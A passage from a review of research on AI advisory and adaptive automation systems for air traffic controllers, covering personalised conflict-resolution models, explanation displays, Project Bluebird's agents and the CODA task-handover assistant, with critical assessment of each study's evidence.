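The survey covers research up to 2024 and includes no repeat of MAHALO's nine combinations. However, researchers in Singapore have trained personal models that work, which MAHALO could not do. Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, recorded eight controllers as they resolved conflicts in a simulated part of Singapore's airspace. The models learned to predict which aircraft each controller would move, when and by how much. Even after Guleria added random errors to the data, the models predicted the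 right aircraft more than 92% of the time, and their average heading error was about five degrees, roughly the size of one nudge in MAHALO.

This took far more data than MAHALO, which had 36 solutions from each person. According to the survey, the researchers recorded over 570 conflict scenarios to train models of just two controllers, and those models could predict only heading changes. An organisation that wanted personal models for hundreds of controllers, covering changes of height and speed as well, would need to record a great many scenarios. The survey suggests starting with a group model and fine-tuning it for each individual.

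When Guleria asked professional controllers to choose between solutions, they picked ones that matched their own strategies in more than 70% of scenarios. The survey describes two controllers whose differences may explain some of the exceptions. The first was highly consistent and accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The second had less radar experience and sometimes adopted a colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. This compares only two people, but if the pattern holds more widely, personalised advice would matter most to experienced controllers, while novices might learn more from advice that differs from their habits.

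Guleria and colleagues also tested the compromise that MAHALO had only recommended. Their method generates several solutions between the controller's usual one and the most efficient one, scores each for similarity and efficiency, and adds the weighted scores. For example, if the usual turn scores 1.0 for similarity and 0.4 for efficiency, and the most efficient turn scores the reverse, equal weights give both a total of 0.7. A turn between them that scores 0.8 on both measures would rank higher. According to the survey, controllers most liked the advice closest to their own style, but they liked the balanced advice almost as much, and the purely efficient advice was less popular. A modest departure from habit may therefore reduce acceptance only slightly, which supports the idea of optimising within a person's preferences.

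Two European projects have since taken up parts of the question. CODA, presented in Bonelli's *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (2025), shifts tasks between controller and machine as conditions change. JARVIS is developing an assistant that uses historical data to "mimic human reasoning", according to *JARVIS* (2025), a web page from ENAC, the French civil aviation university. Eight controllers with more than ten years' experience tried it there in March 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, they worked with a conflict detector alone, with the detector plus advice from a model trained on real controllers' decisions, and with the detector plus advice that followed expert judgement. Unlike MAHALO's main trial, JARVIS included a condition without advice, so it can test whether controllers manage the traffic better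 with an adviser than without one. Soon after the session, SESAR, the European air traffic research programme that runs the project, considered it too early to give even provisional results.

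## Explaining an AI system's advice to air traffic controllers

MAHALO's fuller displays had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded to advice. Much of the question remains open, because MAHALO tried only a diagram and a sentence, and researchers can explain a proposed turn in very different ways. Other trials have used other displays. Most have measured whether people liked what they saw, but one measured whether they noticed faulty advice.

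### What an operator could see

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided transparency into three levels, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 shows the operator a software agent's goal, status and plan. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it takes into account. Level 3 adds the outcomes the agent predicts and how uncertain those predictions are.

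Suppose an AI system proposes that one of two converging aircraft turn right. At level 1, the display shows the turn as a line. At level 2, it marks the slower aircraft that rules out a left turn. At level 3, it gives the predicted distance between the aircraft at their closest point of approach, and how much that distance might shrink if the wind changes. The levels are a useful checklist for designers, but they do not guarantee that the information is correct or that a controller has time to read it.

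Designers can show why a system gave its advice by explaining how its model works. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes two common techniques, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input, such as an aircraft's speed, height or position, influenced the model's output. For the right turn, they might show that the other aircraft's speed counted most. This kind of explanation helps a developer discover that a model relies on something irrelevant, but a controller with seconds to decide learns little from it about whether the turn is safe.

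Instead of explaining the model, designers can also show its advice against the constraints of the traffic, as the solution space diagram does. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes the principle that the display marks the safe options and controllers make their own decision within them. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre began operating a display of this kind in 2024. Such a display needs no AI system, because software can draw the safe and unsafe headings from the aircraft's positions and speeds. A controller could therefore use it to check a turn suggested by any source, including a colleague.

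Explanations may not reflect a model's real reasons. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case, so its account can be plausible and still differ from what the network computed. A constraint display avoids this problem because it describes the traffic rather than the model. But it cannot show why the system preferred one safe turn to another, which was the gap Westin and colleagues had found in both MUFASA and MAHALO.

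Another approach is to build a system whose reasoning people can inspect directly. Zou and colleagues built a route planner that works through a visible tree of options. They distinguish being able to inspect the planner's reasoning from understanding it, and they did not test whether people understood it.

### Whether controllers want explanations

The European project ARTIMATION compared three ways of presenting the same kind of advice. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024) used a genetic algorithm. This type of algorithm generates many candidate solutions to a conflict, then repeatedly keeps mostly the best ones and alters and combines them. The algorithm scored each candidate on how long any conflicts lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many changes of direction they needed.

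| Display | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Black box | The new flight paths, the instructions in order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft |
| Heat map | The proposed solution, with green areas where aircraft could safely go and red areas where they would conflict |
| Storyboard | The solution step by step, a less efficient alternative, and what the controller would have to do after a delay |

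The name "black box" is a little misleading. In Chen's terms, this display already covered level 1 and some of level 3, since it gave the paths and the expected distance. The heat map added part of a reason, and the storyboard added an alternative and more about the future. The trial therefore compared a fairly informative display with two fuller ones, and had no condition without advice. (Hurter and colleagues use their own three levels, called description, prediction and prescription, which do not correspond to Chen's.)

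The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to finish training. For each conflict, they watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the advice for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they wanted and answered questions. They did this three times with each display, the first time as a warm-up.

Participants found the black box, the plainest display, significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = .033) or the storyboard (p < .001), and easier to understand than the storyboard (p = .030). Much of this result came from the experts, all 11 of whom preferred the black box. Among the students, six chose the black box, three the heat map and one the storyboard, and their acceptability ratings did not differ significantly between displays. Trust did not differ significantly between displays in either group.

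Experts said that the black box let them decide faster and that the heat map could hide important radar information. Several participants feared that studying an explanation would narrow their attention to one conflict while traffic elsewhere in the sector kept moving. Hurter and colleagues therefore recommend omitting explanations when a controller must decide very quickly, and using them in training, planning and reviews after the event.

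This is the best evidence that explanations take too much time, but it consists mainly of opinions. The researchers did not report whether people decided more slowly or drew better solutions with the fuller displays. The experts also had reason to favour the black box, which looked most like the tools they already used, and a short training session was unlikely to overcome years of habit.

The heat map had another weakness that more practice would not fix. It showed which other paths were safe, but not the scoring rules the algorithm had used to choose among them. Experienced controllers said they sometimes moved several aircraft a little so that no single flight suffered too much, while the algorithm tended to move fewer. A controller who disagreed with the algorithm about how to share the delay could not see from the heat map why it had chosen differently.

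#### The same trial, measured by brain activity

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in a second ARTIMATION paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*. They left out the storyboard and compared the heat map with the black box. They estimated workload from electrical activity at the scalp, dividing the strength of a rhythm at the front of the head, which tends to rise with mental effort, by the strength of a rhythm further back, which tends to fall.

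Estimated workload was lower with the heat map (p = .034) for both experts and students. The display accounted for less than 2% of the total variation in the workload index, though most of that variation was between individuals. Participants did not expect either display to improve their work more than the other (p = .620), but they reported being more willing to use the heat map (p = .048).

The result on willingness is hard to believe as it stands. The two papers describe groups that match in size, age, sex and occupation, so they almost certainly studied the same 21 people. Cartocci and colleagues measured willingness with two questions, one about wanting to use the tool in future and one about liking the interface. Hurter and colleagues had combined the same two questions into their measure of acceptability, and found that the black box scored significantly higher. The papers may have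 analysed different scenarios, but neither explains the reversal. Until someone does, it would be unwise to cite the later paper as evidence that controllers want heat maps. It also cannot count as independent support for the earlier paper's findings.

The workload result does not conflict with the earlier paper, but its meaning is uncertain. Controllers may work less hard because the picture is clear, or because it looks convincing and they have stopped checking. Measuring errors would distinguish between these explanations. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that heat maps could lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions, but acknowledge that they had no data on speed, accuracy or errors.

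#### Explaining only when the controller disagrees

Explaining advice selectively can save time. According to Cartocci and colleagues, a 2025 study by Fennedy and colleagues found that explanations were most valuable when controllers had to document a decision or when the advice conflicted with their own judgement. When the advice matched what they expected, explanations were often unnecessary and could overload them. MAHALO had reached much the same conclusion in its guidelines.

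Explaining only the minority of turns that look odd to a controller would avoid most of the extra work. But nothing would trigger an explanation when the controller and the system make the same mistake. The system would need another trigger for those cases, such as low confidence in its data or a third aircraft close to the advised path.

### Whether a richer display exposes faulty advice

In 2017, researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether people could tell that advice was based on wrong data when the display they would use to check it relied on the same data.

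The problem comes from combining ground radar, which measures where an aircraft is, with the position, speed and other details that the aircraft itself broadcasts. Field studies had found broadcast positions that differed from radar by up to 7.5 nautical miles. In the experiment, the main display showed radar positions, but the solution space diagram and the advice used the broadcasts. When one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, the diagram drew its conflict zone in the wrong place. This could leave a gap that looked safe, but an aircraft steered into it would eventually come too close to another. The only clue was that the triangle marking the conflict zone no longer pointed towards the right aircraft.

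All 16 participants could open the diagram. Eight also had a tool that linked it to the radar picture. Clicking a triangle highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. The participants were students and staff who knew the diagram well, but none was a professional controller. They supervised simulated traffic at three times normal speed and had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, after which the system would carry it out. In each faulty scenario, three of the four pieces of advice were wrong. The researchers had warned everyone that position errors could occur.

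Participants with the linking tool were better at finding the faulty aircraft and explaining what was wrong with its data, but only in the more complex traffic (p = .046). They also rejected more of the wrong advice, though not significantly more in statistical terms. Both groups accepted wrong advice quite often, and one person in each group rejected none of it.

Part of the reason was that, in this experiment, responding to the advice gave the participant manual control of that aircraft. Accepting a turn away from a conflict meant giving at least one more instruction later, while rejecting it meant giving at least two. Some people therefore accepted advice they doubted and then corrected it. Others noticed a problem but mistook it for mere inefficiency, and accepted the advice with a small adjustment. This is another reason to distrust acceptance as a measure, even of whether people noticed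 an error.

One objection to explanations is that they persuade people without informing them. The route-planner experiment, in which a visible reason doubled compliance, shows that this is a real danger. In Delft, the linking tool seems to have had the opposite effect. In the simpler faulty scenario, people who had the tool opened more diagrams and took longer to respond, although the researchers had expected it to make them quicker. A display that helps people trace advice back to particular aircraft can apparently make them check more.

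But more checking is useful only if it helps controllers tell good advice from bad. In the simpler traffic, the group with the linking tool agreed less with the advice whether or not there was a fault, which looks more like general suspicion than an ability to spot faults. Practice in using the tool may matter as much as having it. The fastest way to find a fault was to click on the triangles nearest the advised path and see which aircraft lit up. Only three of the eight found this method, and two of those three rejected nearly all the wrong advice.

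With 16 people and many measures, a p-value of .046 is weak evidence, and the experiment had no group without the diagram. It still comes closer than the ARTIMATION trials to what an organisation needs to know. It also shows that a constraint display, even when it is independent of the model's reasoning, is not an independent check on the data unless it uses a different source.

### What controllers looked for in Hawk and Falcon

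Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK. Its researchers have built software agents that control simulated traffic, and have asked controllers and instructors to judge the agents as they would a person.

Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes. Falcon starts with a planned path for each aircraft and repeatedly adjusts the paths, searching for the most efficient set that is safe and takes every aircraft to its agreed exit.

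The researchers tested both on exercises from the five-month basic course for NATS trainees. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes three half-hour examinations. In each, an instructor watches the agent and writes a report, and a certified assessor then decides whether each skill is satisfactory. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs by agents and human trainees. Their scores agreed reasonably well, and were about as consistent for agents as for trainees.

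| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk improved because its developers could act on the written reports. For example, the assessor had found Hawk's plans short-sighted, so the developers changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

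Neither agent let aircraft get too close in the runs the assessor's comments describe, but instructors expect more than that when they grade safety. A trainee must *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that remain safe if the wind changes, a pilot responds late or nobody issues another instruction. If one aircraft has to climb through another's height, a safe method is to stop its climb 1,000 feet below the other until the two have passed. An agent that lets it keep climbing because the predicted paths just miss each other may fail on safety even if its predictions are right every time.

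A display that shows only the predicted closest point of approach could make such a climb look acceptable. Controllers would also need to see what happens if the prediction is wrong, which is the part of Chen's transparency level 3 that is easiest for designers to leave out.

#### Relevant aircraft and plans

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, at work. When an observer selected an aircraft, coloured circles marked the other aircraft that the agent treated as relevant to it and, for Falcon, lines showed the planned paths. The researchers had chosen these two features after discussions with controllers. Hawk does not plan beyond its next instruction, so observers had to infer its intentions from a list of its past actions.

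The controllers first asked whether Hawk was focusing on the right traffic. In one case, Hawk had circled an aircraft because another was catching up with it. The controllers worked out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. The circles let them identify this fault without an explanation of Hawk's code.

The controllers also asked whether the instructions made sense for that traffic. Hawk kept one aircraft on an assigned heading when a competent controller would have let it resume its own route. They could see what Hawk was doing but could not understand why. They valued Falcon's complete plans, but Falcon was the more complicated agent, and the extra information made it harder to follow. One controller found the plans "a lot to interpret", since a plan for one aircraft depended on plans for several others.

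Seeing the agent's reasoning did not necessarily make controllers trust it. One described becoming steadily more negative as the agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not be trusted if its work falls below professional standards. Transparency was still useful, because the display helped people to withhold trust for a reason, but developers can't count on an explanation to make up for mediocre advice.

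The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not give the number of controllers. The controllers were also observing rather than running a sector, and had time to talk. Still, their comments fit the test that instructors apply. Strategic conformance concerns one person's habits, but these controllers objected mostly to departures from good practice that they expected any competent colleague to recognise. If that holds more widely, learning the shared standard may improve an AI system's advice more than learning individual styles.

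### How controllers come to trust a tool

Controllers already work with imperfect tools, and two field studies for Bluebird describe how they manage. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025) draws on observations of work in two UK operations rooms and training in simulators, and on discussions with instructors and 12 controllers.

One controller recalled that when they wanted an aircraft to climb, a conflict-detection tool would flag many possible conflicts. At least half were never real, so the controller had to become good at weeding them out. Another said that about 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" and that experience had taught them where to be careful. Procter and Rouncefield say that controllers know a tool's "trust contours", the situations in which it is reliable and those in which it is not. They argue that an AI tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable,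 as long as controllers can learn its trust contours too.

Controllers learn much of this from each other. They work in "watches", groups that share the same shifts, and members of a watch exchange tips about shortcuts and weaknesses. Different watches use the same equipment somewhat differently. When a manufacturer explains a tool, controllers therefore already have their watch's own ideas about how it behaves.

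*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes trust between people as equally conditional. Controllers may leave more unsaid with a colleague whose style they know well, and use shortcuts that save time and fuel. They make their intentions explicit and work more cautiously when the colleague is newly qualified. Strangers can work together because they trust the institution whose training and tests qualified them both.

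When controllers doubt a tool, they draw on known problem cases, their understanding of how it works and what their other tools show. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone. These habits suggest using explanations to help controllers learn when the system fails, which is a more modest purpose than persuading them to accept a particular turn. Most of this learning can happen before or after the shift, when they have more time.

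The comparison with colleagues has limits. Endsley warned that if a system keeps learning, its strengths and weaknesses can change without any visible sign. A controller also needs enough skill to recognise a poor suggestion. UK controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their qualification for a sector. Procter and Rouncefield suggest continued hands-on work and rotating roles for anyone who supervises an agent. People judge an explanation by comparing it with what they would have done, so no display can replace that practice.

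### Mallard's two views

The third Bluebird agent, Mallard, separates explanations for learning from those for live work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the design. Mallard is for airspace where aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided routes with parallel lanes on either side, so it can choose among lanes, heights and speeds instead of every possible heading.

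Every few seconds, Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic. If it predicts a conflict, it classifies the encounter by how the two aircraft are climbing or descending, the angle between their paths and their relative speeds. It then takes the first suitable manoeuvre, such as moving both aircraft into parallel lanes, from a ranked list that its developers drew up with experts, and simulates the whole sector again. The simulations include changes in the wind, slow responses from pilots and a loss of radio contact. The assessor thought Hawk and Falcon handled these contingencies too casually. If the manoeuvre causes a new conflict, Mallard tries to solve that too, or goes back and tries the next manoeuvre on the list. If it finds no complete solution within three steps, it moves the aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts the controller.

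The detailed view is for training and validation. Instructors and controllers can inspect the plan for any aircraft, including the condition that will trigger each instruction. They can also replay how Mallard classified a conflict, which manoeuvre it chose and how the plan changed as a result. The minimal view for live work shows the proposed paths, the points at which instructions will be due, the instructions ready to issue, and any conflicts, along with suggested solutions. It shows the reasons only if the controller asks for them.

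Mallard's replay is the most direct response to the complaint that explanations take too long, and it matches what the experts in ARTIMATION wanted. It also addresses the worry about invented reasons better than SHAP or LIME can, because it records the steps that produced the decision. The trade-off is that Mallard can only use manoeuvres in its library, and Kent and colleagues would hand control back to people or other tools when severe weather closes the fixed routes.

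An accurate record of an AI system's reasoning can still mislead if the data are wrong. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the aircraft data or the simulation would affect Mallard's decisions. In a case like the Delft experiment, the replay would show how Mallard reached an unsafe plan from a false aircraft position, and every step would look sensible. The minimal view would show even less, unless its designers added a warning when radar and broadcast positions disagree.

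In early walkthroughs, UK controllers found that Mallard's logic broadly resembled their own. Mallard has also resolved conflicts in a small number of simple test scenarios. The researchers have built prototypes of both views but have not yet evaluated either with controllers. They leave open how much the live view should show and how a controller should override a suggestion.

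## Dividing tasks between a controller and an AI assistant

Mallard's designers left open how a controller should override an assistant. This was a central question for the European project CODA, which ran from September 2023 to February 2026. Its researchers designed an assistant that takes over routine tasks when an air traffic controller is about to become too busy, and lets the controller take them back. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant's rules and what expert controllers thought of them.

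The resulting design is more cautious than the one announced by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which funded the project. The announced assistant would decide how to act and might raise the level of automation, switch on more AI tools or request a split of the sector.

### What the assistant may take over

CODA has no role in separating aircraft. It can take on a task only if the task does not create, change or replace an instruction on which separation depends, and does not immediately affect the distance between aircraft. The task must also have limited consequences, and the controller must be able to see, interrupt and reverse it. Nothing in the traffic or radio communication may make the delegation ambiguous.

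CODA may therefore help with an instruction in one situation but not in another. For example, it may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but not with one that keeps two aircraft apart. A shortcut is acceptable if it crosses no other traffic, but not if it is meant to solve a conflict. The controller handles flights in a suspected conflict.

MAHALO's adviser dealt with the conflicts themselves, whereas CODA takes over the routine tasks around them. CODA's approach avoids most disagreements about style, since few controllers have a personal way of assigning a transponder code. But it also leaves the controller with the hard tasks, as Bainbridge warned. The controllers whom Veyrié and colleagues consulted saw a related danger of losing their skills, and recommended moderate use.

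### Who decides when help is needed

Support is adaptable when the person chooses when to use it, and adaptive when the system activates it automatically. For example, an autopilot is adaptable if the pilot switches it on before a busy period, and adaptive if it switches itself on because the pilot's heart rate has risen.

Controllers who have to ask for help must find time to do so, usually when they are busiest. A system that steps in uninvited can surprise them or disrupt a plan. CODA, which has three modes, combines the two approaches by letting the system start a change and controllers refuse or reverse it.

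| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking over a task | CODA takes the task when the veto period ends |

Ignoring a message means "no" in Proactive-Light and "yes" in Proactive-Strong, so a controller has to know the current mode to know what ignoring a message will do. Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes partly because more would be harder to keep track of, and the display always shows which one is active.

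CODA chooses the mode from three measures: the complexity of the traffic, the number of routine tasks waiting, and the controller's mental state, which it estimates from signals such as brain activity and heart rate. It rates each measure as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), once for the present and once for the near future, and combines the two ratings:

score = (weight for now × rating now) + (weight for later × predicted rating)

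The weights add up to one. If they are equal, traffic that is medium now and will soon be high scores 2.5. CODA uses the highest of the three scores and moves up a mode if that score stays above a threshold for long enough. The threshold for moving back down is lower, which prevents the system from switching between modes whenever the score fluctuates.

Proactive-Strong also requires a sufficiently reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. This is a sensible precaution. Bonelli reports that in the project's final simulation, predictions of workload and fatigue were reasonable, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate. Veyrié and colleagues say that mental state should support a move to a higher mode when traffic or tasks also justify it, but the formula takes the highest score, which would let mental state trigger the move alone.

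#### An experiment on when to step in

In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) instead tried triggering support based on the quality of the person's decisions. Their system counted "self-complicating" decisions, which create new conflicts. Each time the person turned an aircraft, the system checked whether more pairs of aircraft were now due to come within five nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. To avoid counting unavoidable conflicts, it then compared the result with four alternatives (turning either aircraft left or right).

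Once the count reached a threshold, the system gave advice for 30 seconds. It carried out each advised turn after 15 seconds unless the participant rejected it first.

Eighteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology handled the same traffic four times, with the sector rotated so that they would not recognise it. They received help after making one, two or three decisions that complicated their own task, or received no help. Each run lasted 15 minutes at twice normal speed, with about 11 aircraft in the sector at once and nine built-in conflicts. Participants could control aircraft only by turning them. The researchers excluded two people who had performed much worse than the rest.

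Traffic outcomes were best when the automation stepped in after a single such decision. Participants then created about eight new conflicts per run, significantly fewer than with the highest threshold or with no advice, and triggered fewer short-term conflict alerts than in any other condition. The automation created three new conflicts when it ran alone, and most of the difference came from participants rejecting its advice.

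The participants' work did not become noticeably easier. They gave fewer headings when help came early, but they also had to accept or reject advice, so they took no fewer actions overall. Mental demand was slightly lower, but effort and frustration were higher. IJtsma and colleagues conclude that more frequent help increased frustration and reduced acceptance, although neither trend was statistically significant.

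The participants' comments are more convincing. Some had deliberately put an aircraft on a conflicting path to solve an urgent problem, intending to turn it again later. The system treated every turn as final, so it counted these as mistakes and proposed something else. Professionals probably plan further ahead than students, so their plans might conflict with such a system's proposals more often.

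IJtsma and colleagues therefore favour adaptable support, or displays that inform the controller and leave the decision to them. Their experiment gives good reason to doubt adaptive advice on conflicts, but it cannot show that adaptable support works better, because no participant could choose when to get help. CODA avoids the worst of the problem by not handling conflicts. But a controller may hold back a routine instruction on purpose, perhaps to keep the order of arrivals flexible, and CODA has no data on that intention.

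### What expert controllers would accept

Veyrié and colleagues held three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight instructors, each with more than 15 years' experience, and a few students took part. The specific demands about timing came from the last workshop, which only two of the experts attended, so those figures are two people's informed opinions.

CODA's display shows each flight as a card in either the controller's column or CODA's, and the card moves across when responsibility for a task changes. An early version had a third column for unassigned tasks, but the experts questioned it and suggested placing undecided tasks between the other two columns. A timeline shows upcoming tasks, and a small triangle shows whether traffic, tasks or mental state is causing a change of mode. The display gives a brief reason for each takeover, such as high predicted traffic,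 and the controller can open a fuller explanation.

The experts wanted this information on the radar screen, with a symbol beside anything CODA had changed. The prototype used a separate display for technical reasons, so a controller watching the radar would have to look away to check who was handling a flight. But full integration might lead controllers to confuse the assistant's suggestions with information from the certified system.

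The prototype gave controllers five seconds to veto a takeover. The experts called this much too short and asked for ten or, preferably, fifteen. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA had begun it. After that, taking the task back does not undo what CODA has done. The controller becomes responsible for the follow-up and has to correct the result through normal procedures.

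The experts wanted to see changes of mode five or six minutes ahead, because these changes affect how they plan the traffic. They said three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". But a longer preview depends on a longer forecast, so the assistant will more often announce help that turns out to be unnecessary.

The controllers were willing to delegate routine tasks if they could see what CODA was doing and understand the codes it used for each task. They wanted only an alert for fatigue, with details on request, rather than a running commentary on their mental state. They also rejected any assistant that needed constant checking. This is hard to reconcile with the veto, which protects only a controller who checks what the assistant is about to do.

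### A handover, second by second

This invented example follows CODA's rules and uses the 15-second veto that the experts preferred. Flight A is crossing the sector and could take a shortcut. Flight B needs a new transponder code.

| Time | What happens | How the controller can lose track |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Several aircraft will soon enter the sector and routine tasks are building up. CODA offers to handle flight A's shortcut | The offer is on a separate screen, so the controller may miss it |
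| 0:10 | The controller approves, and flight A's card moves to CODA's column | The controller may stop following flight A |
| 0:50 | CODA switches to Proactive-Strong and announces that it will take flight B's code change | Silence now means "yes" |
| 1:05 | The controller is talking to a pilot and does not respond, so flight B's card moves | The controller may think the code change is still theirs |
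| 1:10 | CODA starts flight A's shortcut | The controller may remember the old route |
| 1:20 | An unannounced light aircraft appears near flight A's new path | The newcomer has no card, so CODA's display looks normal |
| 1:25 | The controller takes flight A back | The card returns, which may look as if the shortcut has been cancelled |
| 1:35 | The controller turns flight A away from the light aircraft | Flight B is still in CODA's column |

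The most dangerous period is between 1:20 and 1:35. CODA leaves flights in a suspected conflict to the controller, but this protects flight A only if the system has detected the conflict. The controller also has to decide on a turn while working out where flight A is now heading. A display that returned the card with a note such as "shortcut already started" would help more than one that returned the card alone.

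In a design review described in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) worked step by step through an assistant that sequences take-offs and landings on a single runway. When a flight school began operating without notice, its aircraft appeared on the radar but not in the assistant's sequence, and the controller had to add them by hand. Kirwan and colleagues recommended that the assistant fit such aircraft into the sequence automatically.

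The review found two other ways controllers could lose track of the sequence. If the connection between the assistant and the display fails, the old sequence stays on the screen, so the controller needs a clear sign that the link is down. If controllers change shifts while the sequence is changing, the incoming controller has to understand the traffic and the assistant's latest decision at once. Kirwan and colleagues suggested adding the assistant to the checklist for shift changes. Even without these problems, some participants in an early simulation missed the arrows that marked a new sequence.

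### An assistant for a startled pilot

FOCUS, a cockpit prototype that detects when a pilot is startled, divides the work differently by guiding the pilot's attention while the pilot keeps flying. A startled pilot may think less clearly for about 20 seconds. During that time, FOCUS directs the pilot's attention to one instrument after another, following the standard procedure for the emergency. The support is adaptive because the system detects the need, but it also has an adaptable element because the pilot can switch it on or off at any time. Because FOCUS never takes the controls, it never has to hand them back to the pilot.

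Five airline pilots tried the FOCUS assistant in a first round of simulated lightning strikes, and 12 tried it in a second. In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan reports that it helped them regain awareness and control quickly, but gives no measurements and no comparison with pilots who had no assistant. The pilots had little time for explanations, found red highlighting too strong and suggested adding a voice, which the designers did.

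Kirwan reviewed the design with the FOCUS team, using a checklist of requirements in eight areas. The review raised 27 issues, including whether the system's highlights might interfere with other alarms and how the pilot can tell whether the system is on.

| Area | Requirements | What they mainly rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Established design practice and hazard analysis |
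| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Design principles, accident lessons and expert judgement |
| Sense-making | 44 | Theories of situation awareness, some with experimental support |
| Communication | 21 | Teamwork theory and a few experiments on machines that imitate people |
| Teamworking | 11 | Existing practice in cockpits and control rooms |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Hazard analysis, past incidents and research on automation bias |
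| Competencies and training | 18 | Existing guidance, plus requests from pilots and controllers in the simulations |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Existing guidance, since most prototypes were too early to test it |

(The counts add up to 167, though Kirwan gives a total of 165.)

Experiments support some requirements indirectly. Research on automation bias, for example, supports giving people displays that the AI system has not filtered, so that they can check its output. In one experiment that Kirwan cites, passing off an AI teammate as human did not improve the team's performance, which supports the advice against imitating humans. But nobody derived the list by building systems with and without each feature and comparing them.

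The requirements on switching tasks rely most on judgement. They cover what triggers a change in autonomy, who controls it, whether the person can refuse a task, and whether someone who unexpectedly gets control back has enough information to take over safely. These are the right questions for the episode with flight A, and they follow from Billings' principles and Bainbridge's ironies, but Kirwan cites no trial showing how much information is enough. Kirwan also considers teamworking the area that most urgently needs research. The design teams found the checklist useful, which is evidence that it prompts good discussions but doesn't show that a system meeting all the requirements is safe.

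### Whether handovers are worth the trouble

One objection to all such systems is that passing tasks back and forth creates extra work. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) describes the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a piece of human work and leave everything else unchanged. In practice the person also has to coordinate with the machine.

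Suppose a code change takes a controller ten seconds, while reading CODA's offer and checking the result takes seven. Delegating four such tasks saves 12 seconds. If the controller has to take one back and do it by hand, the saving falls to two seconds.

CODA's final simulation gave the objection some support. In March 2025, four controllers in Madrid worked with a version that, because of technical limits, allocated whole flights instead of single tasks. According to Bonelli, the assistant reduced conflicts when traffic peaked, and the controllers were more vigilant and less stressed. Their mental workload did not change significantly, partly because they were still learning the system and had to monitor the aircraft it managed. Four participants are too few to firmly establish either the benefits or the lack of a workload effect.

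The designers' main answer is to make handovers rarer and more predictable, through the separate thresholds, the minimum time between changes and the preview. A controller can also assign several related tasks with one decision. This saves clicks, but gives a controller who takes a flight back more to catch up on. Veyrié and colleagues propose comparing CODA's changing modes with a fixed mode. Adding a group of controllers who choose the mode themselves would also test IJtsma and colleagues' recommendation.

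The other part of the objection is that handovers blur responsibility. CODA's designers answer that moving a card transfers only the management of a task and that the controller keeps final authority. The cards show who has each task, and a log can record which measure triggered a change. Bonelli reports that the controllers in Madrid found their responsibilities relatively clear.

This works well when the controller has approved the takeover. But in Proactive-Strong, the controller may be answerable for an action they never noticed, like flight B's code change. The log would record that nobody vetoed it, but not whether the controller had seen the message. An organisation could avoid this by allowing only Proactive-Light, but the controller would then have one more decision to make each time the assistant offers help.

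## AI-assisted diagnosis in hospitals

Researchers in Sweden have tested AI-supported breast screening on more than 100,000 women and then checked which cancers were found before the next screening. Studies like this can show whether AI advice improves results for patients. Most of the trials with air traffic controllers could show only whether professionals accepted or liked the advice, and CODA's final simulation involved only four controllers.

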